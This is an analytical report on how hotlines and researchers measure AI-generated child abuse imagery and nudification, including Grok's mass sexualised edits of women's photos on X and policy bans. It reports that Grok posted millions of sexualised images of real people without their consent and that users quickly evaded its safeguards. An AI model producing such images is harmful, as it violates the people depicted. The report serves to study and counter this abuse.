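Hotlines for child sexual abuse material learn of far more AI-made images than journalists do, and trained staff examine many of them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity, finds abuse material online and works to remove it. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit that Congress established, collects reports and passes them to the police.

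For 2025, the IWF published three different growth rates for AI CSAM: 14, 154 and 26,385 per cent. NCMEC's count of reports linked to generative AI rose more than twentyfold in the same year, mostly because one company was checking its training data. Most of these figures also combine fake nudes of real children with images of invented children, so they are only indirect evidence about nudification tools.

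### How a report becomes a statistic

Someone who comes across suspected abuse material can send its web address to the IWF. An analyst opens the page and decides whether it breaks UK law. Assessors then examine individual images and record the age and sex of the children in them. Once they finish, software creates a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets companies find other copies without anyone having to look at them.

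NCMEC receives reports through its CyberTipline, mostly from technology companies. US law requires companies to report suspected abuse material when they become aware of it. The table draws on IWF's *Types of Reports*, IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

| Unit | What counts as one | What can distort a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the IWF | One web address, or one submission from a child | An address can hold one image or thousands |
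| Image | One file with its own hash | A copy with a single altered pixel counts again |
| Video | One file of any length | A clip of a few seconds counts the same as an hour |
| Child | One appearance in an image | The same child can appear in many images |
| Report to NCMEC | One submission from a company or member of the public | It can contain many files or none |

The two hotlines also find material in different ways. According to IWF's *Where Our Reports Come From*, its analysts found 287,152 of the 311,610 reports they confirmed in 2025, or 92 per cent, through their own searches. Outsiders sent 153,485 reports, but only 15 per cent led to criminal material. Many of the rest were duplicates, pages that were already gone or pornography with adult performers. Companies filed over 99 per cent of NCMEC's 21.3 million reports, and five companies filed more than three-quarters.

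The IWF's totals therefore depend on where a team of 17 analysts looks, and NCMEC's totals depend on how a few large companies scan their services and label what they find.

### Why the IWF's growth rates differ

The table combines figures from IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) and Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The 2024 image totals are derived from the published growth rate.

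| What the IWF counted | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI CSAM | 193 in 2024 | 491 in 2025 | +154% |
| AI images and videos together | About 7,000 in 2024 | 8,029 in 2025 | +14% |
| AI videos | 13 in 2024 | 3,443 in 2025 | +26,385% |
| AI still images | About 7,000 in 2024 | 4,586 in 2025 | −35% |
| AI still images | 4,512 in all of 2025 | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 | +40% |

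The number of still images fell by about a third between 2024 and 2025, which the combined total of images and videos does not show. Nearly all the AI material that the IWF found in 2024 was still images, while videos made up 43 per cent of the 2025 total.

The numbers of reports and images can rise and fall separately because some pages contain far more images than others. The totals average about 36 AI files per report in 2024 and 16 in 2025. A few large collections in 2024 could explain the difference. The image totals may also include files that did not come from reports, because the IWF assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from a police database in 2025.

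The percentage increase for videos is huge because the earlier count was only 13. AI videos were about 5 per cent of the 63,682 abuse videos that the IWF confirmed in 2025. Still, the increase is probably the table's best evidence of real change. IWF (2026) notes in its annual report summary that developers released several open-source video models in 2025 and that offenders immediately began using them. Earlier AI videos were also cruder, so analysts should have found them easier to recognise.

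Growth figures also depend on what is counted. heise online's *Watchdog* reported a 380 per cent rise in AI-generated images in 2024, but the figure was for reports. It also gave the number of reports that year as 245, while the IWF later used 193, probably because the later figure covers only realistic material. Comparing the 491 reports of 2025 with 245 instead of 193 gives growth of 100 per cent instead of 154.

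### Searching and recognising

Apart from differences in units, the IWF's count of AI images depends on how many exist, what share of them analysts find and what share of those they recognise as AI-made. Suppose the number of pages with AI CSAM grew by 60 per cent, the share that analysts found doubled and the share they recognised fell by a fifth. The count would rise by 156 per cent, almost exactly the published increase in reports, although the underlying growth was much smaller.

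Analysts have probably paid more attention to AI since they began monitoring it in early 2023. The IWF's confirmed reports of all kinds rose by only 7 per cent in 2025, so more searching overall cannot explain a 154 per cent rise in AI reports. A change in where analysts search could explain it, because they follow leads from one site to the next, and a single forum devoted to AI images could supply many addresses.

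AI-made images have become harder to recognise. Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026) reports that analysts label an image as AI-made if it contains obvious mistakes or the victim says it is fake. Analysts used to look for an overly polished style, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* describes many images from 2025 as poorly lit and grainy, like ordinary photographs. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) adds that analysts often recognise a synthetic image only because they already know the victim.

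AI-made images were 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF confirmed in 2025, so small errors could greatly change the AI count. If analysts mistook AI images for real ones in 1 per cent of the remaining cases, the true number of AI images would be almost twice the published one.

The fall in still images might not be real. If analysts recognised 80 per cent of the AI images they saw in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025, the number they saw rose from about 8,800 to about 9,200. A simpler explanation would be that offenders moved from still images to video, though analysts could also have recognised a smaller share.

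Images from nudification tools are especially hard to identify as AI-altered. Analysts know the faces of children whose abuse images have circulated for years, but are unlikely to recognise a schoolgirl whose classmate has just altered her holiday photo. Unless the image has visible flaws or she reports it, they may count it as a real photograph.

Analysts counted 40 per cent more still images in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. It was only about 1.8 times the 2024 rate, because 2025 was a low year. The six months also included the weeks when sexualised images of children made by the chatbot Grok were in the news, which may have affected both what people made and where analysts looked.

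### Reports from children

Report Remove avoids some of these problems because the reports come from the children in the pictures. The IWF and the counselling service Childline launched it in 2021 to help people under 18 in the UK take down sexual images of themselves. Since 2025, children have been able to say if they think an image is fake.

IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves say* (2026) records 397 reports from children that included at least some suspected fakes in all of 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026, so the monthly rate slightly more than doubled. The number of these reports in which analysts found illegal images rose from 221 to 268.

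Analysts confirmed that the images in the second group were illegal, but the claim that they were fake came from the children. A child may not know how someone made an image, and some may find it easier to call a real picture fake. The option also covers ordinary photo editing, so not every suspected fake involves AI.

Part of the increase must come from growing use of the service. Total submissions to Report Remove rose by 66 per cent in 2025, to 1,894, and about 21 per cent of them included suspected fakes. If submissions had kept growing at that pace and the share of fakes had stayed the same, the service would have received about 330 reports with suspected fakes in the first half of 2026. It received 420, so fakes probably also became a larger share of submissions, unless overall use grew even faster. Some children may also have overlooked the new option in 2025.

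The children who use Report Remove differ from those in AI images. Girls appear in 97 per cent of the AI images that the IWF assessed in 2025, while boys are overrepresented among the children who report to it. Many of these boys are victims of extortion and have an urgent reason to seek help. A girl may never learn that a classmate has made a fake of her, or may tell only a friend. Surveys suggest that far more teenagers know someone has made a fake nude of them than ever contact a hotline.

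### NCMEC's 1.5 million reports

In January 2023, NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives totals of 4,700 reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. On these figures, reports increased 22-fold from 2024 to 2025 and 319-fold from 2023 to 2025. The breakdown for 2025 differs greatly from what the total suggests.

| Reports linked to generative AI in 2025 | Approximate number |
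|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
| Other companies' scans of training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file with a written request | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, with no written request in the report | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
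| AI somehow involved, but too little information to say how | 133,000 |
| Remainder | 70,000 |

The remainder is the 70,000 reports left after subtracting NCMEC's categories from the 1.5 million. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) says NCMEC could not determine AI's role in more than 200,000 reports. That matches the sum of the last two rows, so the remainder probably also lacked detail.

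Only 7,000 reports, or about 0.5 per cent of the total, clearly concern someone who made or had AI CSAM. NCMEC prefers a figure of 182,000, which adds the two rows below the 7,000 in the table. This is a reasonable count of attempted misuse, but most of the reports in it contain no written request, so it is often unclear what the user wanted the AI system to do. The true number of reports about making AI CSAM is therefore probably between 7,000 and 182,000.

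Without Amazon's 1.1 million reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000, which is 85 times the 2023 total and six times the 2024 total. The *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026), from the child-safety research institute Childlight, presents a rise of 8,411 per cent as global growth in reports of AI CSAM. That percentage matches the increase in NCMEC's totals from 2023 to 2025 without Amazon. Those totals come from a US hotline, although 77 per cent of its reports of all kinds concern users abroad. Most of the reports counted do not establish that anyone made an image with AI.

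The sixfold increase is also an unfair comparison, because it excludes Amazon's reports from 2025 but not from 2024, when Amazon AI Services filed 30,759. If NCMEC counted all of those as linked to AI, other sources filed about 36,000 reports in 2024, and their reports increased elevenfold in 2025.

Most of the increase outside Amazon seems to have come in the second half of 2025. NCMEC received 105,000 AI-linked reports from other companies in the first half, 75,000 of them from OpenAI. The total for the year was about 400,000, so nearly 300,000 must have come in the second half. Misuse may have grown, but a rise this sharp could also mean that a few companies had started scanning uploads or labelling reports differently.

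### An ambiguous checkbox

The form that companies use to report to NCMEC has a single checkbox for generative AI. According to the form's technical documentation, ticking it means that a file contains content believed to be AI-made. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies also tick it when they find a real abuse image in training data, when a user uploads one to an AI system, or when someone types a request for abuse material. Companies can explain in a text box why they ticked it, but they do not have to.

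In July 2025, a New York Times article with a headline about AI images flooding the internet reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related abuse material in six months. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports. A press release for a Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-made material was spreading at an alarming rate.

Bloomberg discovered the mistake six months later, in an investigation reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon had been comparing files collected for AI training with a database of known abuse images of real children. It told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-made material, so at least 78 per cent of the "AI-related" reports from the first half of 2025 were not about AI-made CSAM.

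Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied how companies report AI CSAM, wrote to NCMEC the same day, arguing that it had known since at least February 2025 that companies used the checkbox inconsistently, and that it should redesign the form and correct the public's misunderstanding. Pfefferkorn also criticised Amazon for flooding the hotline with unusable reports, and said a few sentences from the company at the start could have prevented the confusion.

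NCMEC replied that it was already modernising its reporting system, which would take several years, but that companies decide what to include in their reports and no form can make up for details they leave out. Amazon's reports had not included even the file or its hash. NCMEC's criticism of Amazon is somewhat more credible because Amazon helps fund it and has a seat on its board, which if anything would give NCMEC a reason to hold back.

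Amazon said it had set its scanner to flag too much rather than miss something, and that it lacked information about where the files came from. Its staff later reviewed all 1,098,047 reports and found that 99.6 per cent were false positives. Amazon confirmed 4,376 as abuse material, retracted the rest and gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed files, so it could evidently recover some of the missing information once it tried. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

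Pfefferkorn was right that the reports did not support the headlines, but went too far in concluding that there had never been a massive increase in AI CSAM, because a lack of good evidence for an increase does not show that there was none. Pfefferkorn relied partly on a NCMEC official's remark that companies other than Amazon had sent AI-related reports in "really, really small volumes". Two months later, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counted about 400,000 AI-related reports from those companies, although only a small share clearly involved AI-made images.

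Companies also fail to label some AI-made images and videos. From 2023 to 2025, they marked about 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. The companies' labels thus overstated how many reports were about AI CSAM and understated how many files were AI-made. The Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* says the coalition's members are developing a standard template for these reports. Childlight recommends separate categories for wholly synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children and mixtures of the two, which would help isolate fake nudes.

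### From reports to prevalence

Reports can rise sharply without a matching change in behaviour. Companies sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after Congress made such reports compulsory. NCMEC attributes this roughly twelvefold increase to the law and says it is only now beginning to see how common the crime is. The IWF also warns that its findings do not measure global prevalence.

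Hotlines are much better at establishing that a kind of abuse exists, because one confirmed case is enough. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI CSAM from 2024 and 2025, and says that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. IWF analysts have found chatbot sites that make abuse images during a conversation, and some of these sites advertised on mainstream social media. The analysts have also seen nudification tools begin to turn a single photo into a sexual video. Surveys with fixed questions would have been slow to reveal either development.

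The evidence on severity is fairly strong for the material that analysts see. In 2025, they placed 65 per cent of AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other abuse videos. The share depends on where analysts search and may not be stable. The Japan Times reported that 1,006 of 1,286 AI videos (78 per cent) were in that category in the first half of the year, which implies about 57 per cent in the second half.

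Trends are more convincing when they appear in sources with different weaknesses. The IWF's count of AI still images and the number of children reporting suspected fakes both rose steeply in the first half of 2026. The IWF's count depends mainly on analysts' searches and the number of reports on children's decisions to seek help, so a change in search methods cannot explain both increases. Publicity about AI images might have influenced both, but real growth in that period seems more likely than not.

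It is much harder to tell how much of this growth came from easier tools. The IWF says that AI has let people with minimal expertise make abuse material, but its analysts attribute many of the images they see to people with powerful hardware and methods that "can take months to master". Analysts search forums and image-hosting sites, where committed offenders post, and cannot see into encrypted chats, so their data is unlikely to include a pupil who makes one fake nude in an app and shows it to friends.

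Hotlines also count material rather than the people who make it, so their data cannot show whether the 3,443 videos came from hundreds of new offenders or a few who each made many. Both hotlines began counting AI material in 2023, after the release of the main open-weight image models, so they have no earlier baseline.

A hotline could conclude that an easier tool led to an image only if it knew which tool the maker used and whether they could have made the image without it. Even the police often cannot find out which tool the maker used.

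## What happened when access was widened or restricted

Natural experiments let researchers study the effect of easier tools without tracing each image to the tool that made it. When a real-world event changes access at one moment, or only for some people, researchers can compare activity before and after, or compare people who were affected with people who weren't. But other things tend to change at the same time, and in every such event involving nudification so far, something else could explain the result.

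### Grok's image editing on X

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. Users can reply to someone's photo with a request to change it, and Grok posts the altered picture in the same conversation. Ding and colleagues cite a May 2025 404 Media article reporting that Grok would already "remove her clothes" in public. The surge came seven months later, after X introduced one-step image editing. Newswav dates the feature to 29 December, while Sunil (2026), in *New Minnesota law bans AI 'nudification' apps*, gives Christmas Day.

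On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026). The total rose fourteenfold, although both counts include harmless pictures.

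The newspaper estimated how many of the 4.4 million images were sexualised by running two AI models on 525,000 of them. One model detected women and the other detected sexual content, and staff checked a selection by hand. The deliberately conservative estimate was 41 per cent, or 1.8 million images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images posted over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's figures, in which 12,995 of the 20,000 were sexualised, or about 3 million when scaled up to the full set.

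| Estimate | Period | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |

Sampling error could change the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way, and its extra two days explain little of the gap between it and the newspaper's estimate. Most of the gap comes from definitions. The Center included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Bouchaud (2026) found in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for AI Forensics, that 81 per cent of the images of people in minimal clothing showed women. If the same was true of the 3 million, about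 2.4 million showed women, which is 600,000 more than the newspaper's estimate. The rest of the gap is probably because the newspaper defined sexual images more strictly.

None of these estimates measured consent. Some users must have altered pictures of themselves, as Musk did, but they seem to have been a small minority. Bouchaud found that 97.5 per cent of replies that called on Grok came from someone other than the author of the original post. But that figure includes replies that only asked Grok a question, and the author of a post is not always the person in the photo.

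Many of the images are also less explicit than a fake nude, since a typical request on X was for a bikini or transparent clothing. The 1.8 million therefore cannot simply be added to the output of nudification tools. The harm may still be comparable, because Grok posted the picture publicly, often underneath the woman's own photo.

An hourly rate is also widely quoted. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day in early January. Kamachee and colleagues give a peak of 7,751. Even that peak is below the average of about 8,300 an hour implied by the newspaper's conservative estimate. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that sexualised pictures made up 85 per cent of the output Oh examined, so Oh must have seen about 7,900 images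 of all kinds an hour. The newspaper's data imply that Grok produced about 20,000 an hour, so Oh probably saw fewer than half of them, and the sexual ones may have been easier to find.

Oh found 79 such images an hour at five other leading websites, though accounts differ on whether that is an average or a combined figure. This comparison covers only publicly visible images. Nudification tools usually deliver results privately, and the ten busiest sites had about 54 million visits a month that winter, so it is unclear whether Grok made more images than they did.

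### Ease, publicity and imitation

The surge came when X users no longer had to find a separate tool, pay for it or upload a photo. At about the same time, one of the most followed people on the platform showed them what Grok could do. New technical ability and lower skill requirements cannot explain the surge, because Grok had been able to do much the same thing since May and nudification tools had required almost no skill since 2019.

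Subtracting one published total from the other roughly separates these causes. The 4.6 million total covers images from 29 December to 8 January, and the 4.4 million total starts two days later, so about 200,000 images date from 29 and 30 December. That leaves only about 110,000 for the seven days before.

| Period | Images of all kinds per day |
|---|---|
| 22–28 December, before the feature by Newswav's date | About 16,000 |
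| 29–30 December, after the feature but before Musk's post | About 100,000 |
| 31 December–8 January | About 490,000 |

On these figures, output rose about sixfold when the feature arrived and another fivefold after Musk's post. Both the ease of the tool and the publicity mattered, and neither clearly mattered more. However, the 200,000 is a small difference between two large totals from different organisations, and a 4 per cent error in either total could erase the jump on 29 December. The split also depends on Newswav's date for the feature being correct.

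Even perfect daily figures could not completely separate the effect of easier access from that of publicity. A new feature on a screen that millions of people see every day is itself publicity, and publicity has more effect when people can act on it at once. If altering a photo had taken 40 hours, Musk's post would have led to very few images. Something similar happened in 2019, when Vice's article sent a rush of visitors to an app that needed no skill. Because the two effects multiply each other, it may be a mistake to assign each a share of the surge.

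Imitation probably kept the surge going. Bouchaud found that 95 per cent of messages mentioning Grok were replies to other posts, so onlookers could see what to ask for and how to word it. CIR, an organisation that investigates online abuse, examined 1,625 requests from a single hour on 7 January for its rapid analysis *Grok'd*. More than half used similar or repeated wording. The true share may be lower, because CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, which guarantees some repetition. Musk also kept attention on Grok, celebrating its growth and features in at least 30 posts on 7 and 8 January, by Indicator's count.

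The surge involved many people. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 accounts, an average of 2.4 each. Heavy users would have made other images that the sample missed, so the true average was higher, and nobody can calculate the total number of users from the sample. Still, 8,500 accounts in a partial sample of eight days is very different from the 4chan board, where 61 named users posted a fifth of the material. Many of the 8,500 had presumably never visited a nudification website, but this is a guess because the data do not include their histories.

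CIR also points out that other image generators with basic safeguards, such as ChatGPT, have been "far less visibly abused at scale". The comparison is useful because those tools are just as easy to use, but imperfect because they do not post their results on a social network, so abuse would be less visible even if it were equally common.

### What the January limits changed

X restricted Grok in two steps. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that on 9 January Grok began telling X users they needed a paid subscription to make or edit images, which had been free up to a daily limit. Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January. On 14 January, X announced it would also block attempts to put real people in revealing clothing.

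Conger and colleagues found that the first limit significantly reduced the number of images. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share depicting people in minimal clothing fell from about half in its first sample to below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. That would mean at least 80 per cent fewer sexualised images on X if the total number of images had stayed the same, and the total had also fallen.

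The share had dropped before the announced block could have had much effect. X may have tightened its filters earlier than it said, which is how AI Forensics interprets the drop. People who make such pictures on a whim may also be less willing to pay than Grok's other users, so the charge removed them first. The fashion for bikini pictures may also have been fading. Conger and colleagues found that Grok later ignored most requests for bikinis, which is direct evidence that a filter was eventually working, but nobody can say how much of the fall came from the filter and how much from the charge.

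CIR notes that subscribers normally leave billing details, which makes them easier to identify and makes it harder for them to return after a ban. Someone who could easily afford the subscription may still decide against it to keep their name off the request. The paywall's effect is therefore poor evidence of how sensitive offenders are to price alone.

Neither limit applied everywhere. Grok's separate app and website still made images without a subscription after 9 January, and AI Forensics found they produced far more explicit pictures than the account on X did, including full nudity. CIR's analysts took only 15 minutes on 9 January to identify two ways users were evading the safeguards. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes sexualised images still appearing long after the limits took effect.

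Some users surely moved from X to the app or website, where researchers cannot see what they make, so the fall on X is an upper limit on how far the total fell. It seems unlikely that most of the missing images were made elsewhere, because many of the requests were replies meant to embarrass someone in front of an audience, and the app has no such audience.

### A model that was less useful for sexual images

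Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and the second in November. Both had open weights, but the company filtered adult content out of the second version's training data. The two releases come close to a test of what happens when a developer makes a model less suitable for sexual images without restricting access to it.

Kamachee and colleagues searched a large model-sharing site for images made with each version, using three sexual search terms. They found at least 179,345 results for version 1 and 128 for version 2, a ratio of about 1,400. The true ratio is probably higher, because the site shows at most 100,000 results per search and one term reached that limit.

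But people may simply have preferred version 1. If hardly anyone used version 2 for anything, there would be few sexual images from it whatever its training data contained. Kamachee and colleagues also counted the modified versions of each model that users had shared, which helps test this explanation.

| Shared models | Version 1 | Version 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 199 |
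| Other (calculated from published ratios) | About 76,000 | About 930 | About 80 |
| Sexual models for each other model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.5 |

Version 1 had about 80 times as many non-sexual models, so general popularity accounts for most of the 199-fold difference in sexual models. After allowing for popularity, users were about 2.5 times as likely to build a sexual model on version 1. The same adjustment cuts the difference in images from about 1,400-fold to roughly 17-fold, which is still large. The adjustment is reliable only if the number of non-sexual models is a fair measure of how much people used each version.

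This adjustment may go too far, because the filter itself may have made version 2 unpopular. Kamachee and colleagues quote Reddit users who said the community had abandoned it because it could not make sexual images. If those users also built and shared most of the other models, their departure would have reduced the non-sexual total too. Other users complained that version 2 was also worse at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. The filter's effect therefore lies between 17-fold and 1,400-fold for sexual images, and between 2.5-fold and 199-fold for sexual models.

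None of these ratios measures how many sexual images the filter prevented. The filter on version 2 could do little while version 1 remained available, because anyone who found the new model unsuitable could keep using the old one. It might have done much more if Stability AI had applied it to version 1 in August, but there is no way to observe that.

A developer's statement that it filtered its training data is also a weak guide to how people will use its model. Alibaba reported filtering the data for Wan, the open-weight video model that made most of the videos on the 4chan board, but gave no details. Kamachee and colleagues found that Wan accounted for 94 per cent of the sexual videos and 91 per cent of the other videos in their search of the sharing site, so its use for sexual content there roughly matched its general popularity. On Reddit, Wan's share of sexual material was 2.5 times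 its share of other material. Either way, Alibaba's filtering did not have the effect that Stability AI's did.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the closure of MrDeepFakes

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a US federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, after the president had indicated he would sign it. MrDeepFakes, one of the best-known websites for sharing sexual deepfakes and learning to make them, closed on 5 May after a service provider withdrew. At its peak, the site hosted 43,000 videos.

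In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) tested whether the threat of prosecution deterred people or only moved them to similar sites. Activity on those sites should have fallen if people were deterred and grown if they had moved. The study looked at 4chan and two sites it calls Website A and Website B. The two events were a week apart, so the study treats them as one.

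A simple comparison of activity before and after would be misleading if the whole site was growing. The researchers therefore used a synthetic control, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the event. They took weekly counts of posts from November 2024 to September 2025 and proceeded as follows:

1. Choose the part of each site that is devoted to synthetic intimate imagery or requests for it.
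2. Find a weighted average of the site's other pornographic sections that closely tracks this part before 28 April.
3. Continue the same weighted average after 28 April, and treat it as the expected level.
4. Subtract the expected level from the actual number of posts.

If y₁(t), y₂(t) and so on are the posts in each comparison section in week t, and w₁, w₂ and so on are weights that add up to one, then:

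Expected posts in week t = w₁y₁(t) + w₂y₂(t) + … + wₙyₙ(t)

To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the procedure for each comparison section as if the event had affected it. For every section, they divided the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it. If the deepfake section has the largest ratio among the 27 sections, the probability of its ranking first by chance is 1 in 27, or 0.037.

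| Section | Weekly gap from expected level | Rank of ratio | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests: posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes: posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated: posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated: newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
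| Website B, fakes: posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities: posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

The increase on 4chan was about a third of the board's weekly average of 10,300 posts. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from the board and classed 86 per cent as requests for synthetic intimate imagery, mostly of private individuals such as classmates, co-workers and girlfriends.

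These results are good evidence that the Act's passage and the closure did not cause a large fall on the three sites, but much weaker evidence for the study's conclusion that the two events caused the increases. On Website A, posts began to exceed the expected level in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. When the researchers moved the start date to 16 March, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, the ratio for posts rose from 79 to 635. Users may have been anticipating new laws, as the researchers suggest, but something unrelated may also have changed in March.

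4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the vote, so its return overlaps with the event. A backlog of requests could explain a busy week or two, but not an increase that lasted for months. With only ten sections to compare, the smallest p-value the test could produce was 0.1, which researchers would not normally call significant.

On Website B, the increase was in a section that can include sexual images of invented people. The sections for fakes and celebrities, which are more likely to show real people, had no significant change. The researchers acknowledge that users may also have changed how they labelled their posts.

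Posts displaced from MrDeepFakes seem too few to account for most of the rise on Website A. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepFakes, or about 130 a week over its seven years. The site was probably busier towards the end, but weekly posts on Website A alone rose by 737.

Better tools, such as the open-weight video models of 2025, are a more likely source. They would increase posts in a deepfake section without affecting the ordinary pornography sections used to estimate the expected level. The synthetic control cannot distinguish this from an effect of the law. The law may even have slightly reduced activity, but the growth in AI hid the reduction.

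The study also tested the effect of announcing a law more than the effect of enforcing it, since Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign that any of the sites were taking material down. The people in the study were already posting on forums or asking strangers there for help, so they are probably more committed than a pupil using an app.

### A ban on models of real people

The large model-sharing site that Kamachee and colleagues had searched came under pressure from new laws and payment companies, and in May 2025 it banned models designed to reproduce real people. 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to people who make synthetic intimate imagery. Users then organised an effort to archive more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to another site, whose rules prohibited sexual content made without consent. The second site left some of them up for nearly five months despite repeated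 requests to remove them.

The re-uploads kept the models available, but the ban may still have reduced their use, because someone who wanted a model of a particular actress now had to know that the archive existed and find it. Estimating how many people did so would require download counts from before and after the move, not just the number of models. The ban also came within weeks of the TAKE IT DOWN Act's passage, so it is another change whose effect the synthetic-control study could not isolate.

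It probably mattered less for private individuals. Few people would share a model of someone's classmate, and most nudification tools don't need one. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* reports that AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on a large model-sharing site. Seven undressed a woman when plainly asked to, and only 3 per cent of all the tools in the audit had any moderation.

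### Minnesota's two-month ban

Minnesota banned nudification tools themselves from 1 August 2026. According to the Minnesota House Research Department (2026), the law prohibits the owner of a website, app or program from letting people use it to nudify an image, and bans advertisements for such a service. The penalty is up to $500,000 per violation.

Minnesota's law exempts software that requires the user's technical skill, which the legislature defined as the "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment". Photo-editing software therefore remains legal, even though a skilled person could use it to make an identical image. Few laws so directly target the drop in effort needed to make these images. In effect, Minnesota tried to restore the conditions of 2017, when people had to learn how to make a fake nude before they could produce one.

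xAI argued that the ban violated its right to free speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that a district judge twice refused to block the law, mainly because the company had waited almost three months to sue. On 2 October, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

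The ruling created an unusually good natural experiment, because the ban began in Minnesota on a known date and stopped on another two months later. If the ban worked, visits from Minnesota should have fallen in August relative to neighbouring states and recovered in October. Any other explanation would have to account for both changes. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, although traffic companies may hold the data. The main difficulty would be people who use software to hide their location, since they would seem to have left Minnesota while still making the same visits. Companies may also have seen little reason to comply with a law that a court might soon suspend.

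### The EU ban on its first day

The European Union's ban is much broader and applies from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that create realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. Euronews (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

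On the morning the EU's ban on AI nudifiers started, nine of the ten most visited nudification websites were still reachable from Germany and Italy, Mantzarlis (2026) reported with Benjamin Shultz for Indicator in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. They tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman. None refused the picture because of its content, eight began to undress her without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. At least two sites sent the photos to what they labelled as an open-weight model from Alibaba. This is more direct evidence of which models such services use than earlier studies had.

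The audit measured whether the sites had complied, not whether the ban reduces abuse. Because it took place on the ban's first day, it can show only that most sites had not withdrawn in advance. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) relays WIRED's reporting that eight of the ten sites operate from outside the EU, and that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had not yet appointed an authority to enforce the ban. Austria's Green party, Grüne (2026), compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit without cameras.

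The test also could not prove that a site was breaking the law, because the woman in the picture did not exist and there was no identifiable person whose consent was missing. In principle, a site could accept an invented face and reject a real one, although that is hard to believe because these sites relied on checkboxes. Mantzarlis suggests letting investigators test the sites with real photos donated for the purpose.

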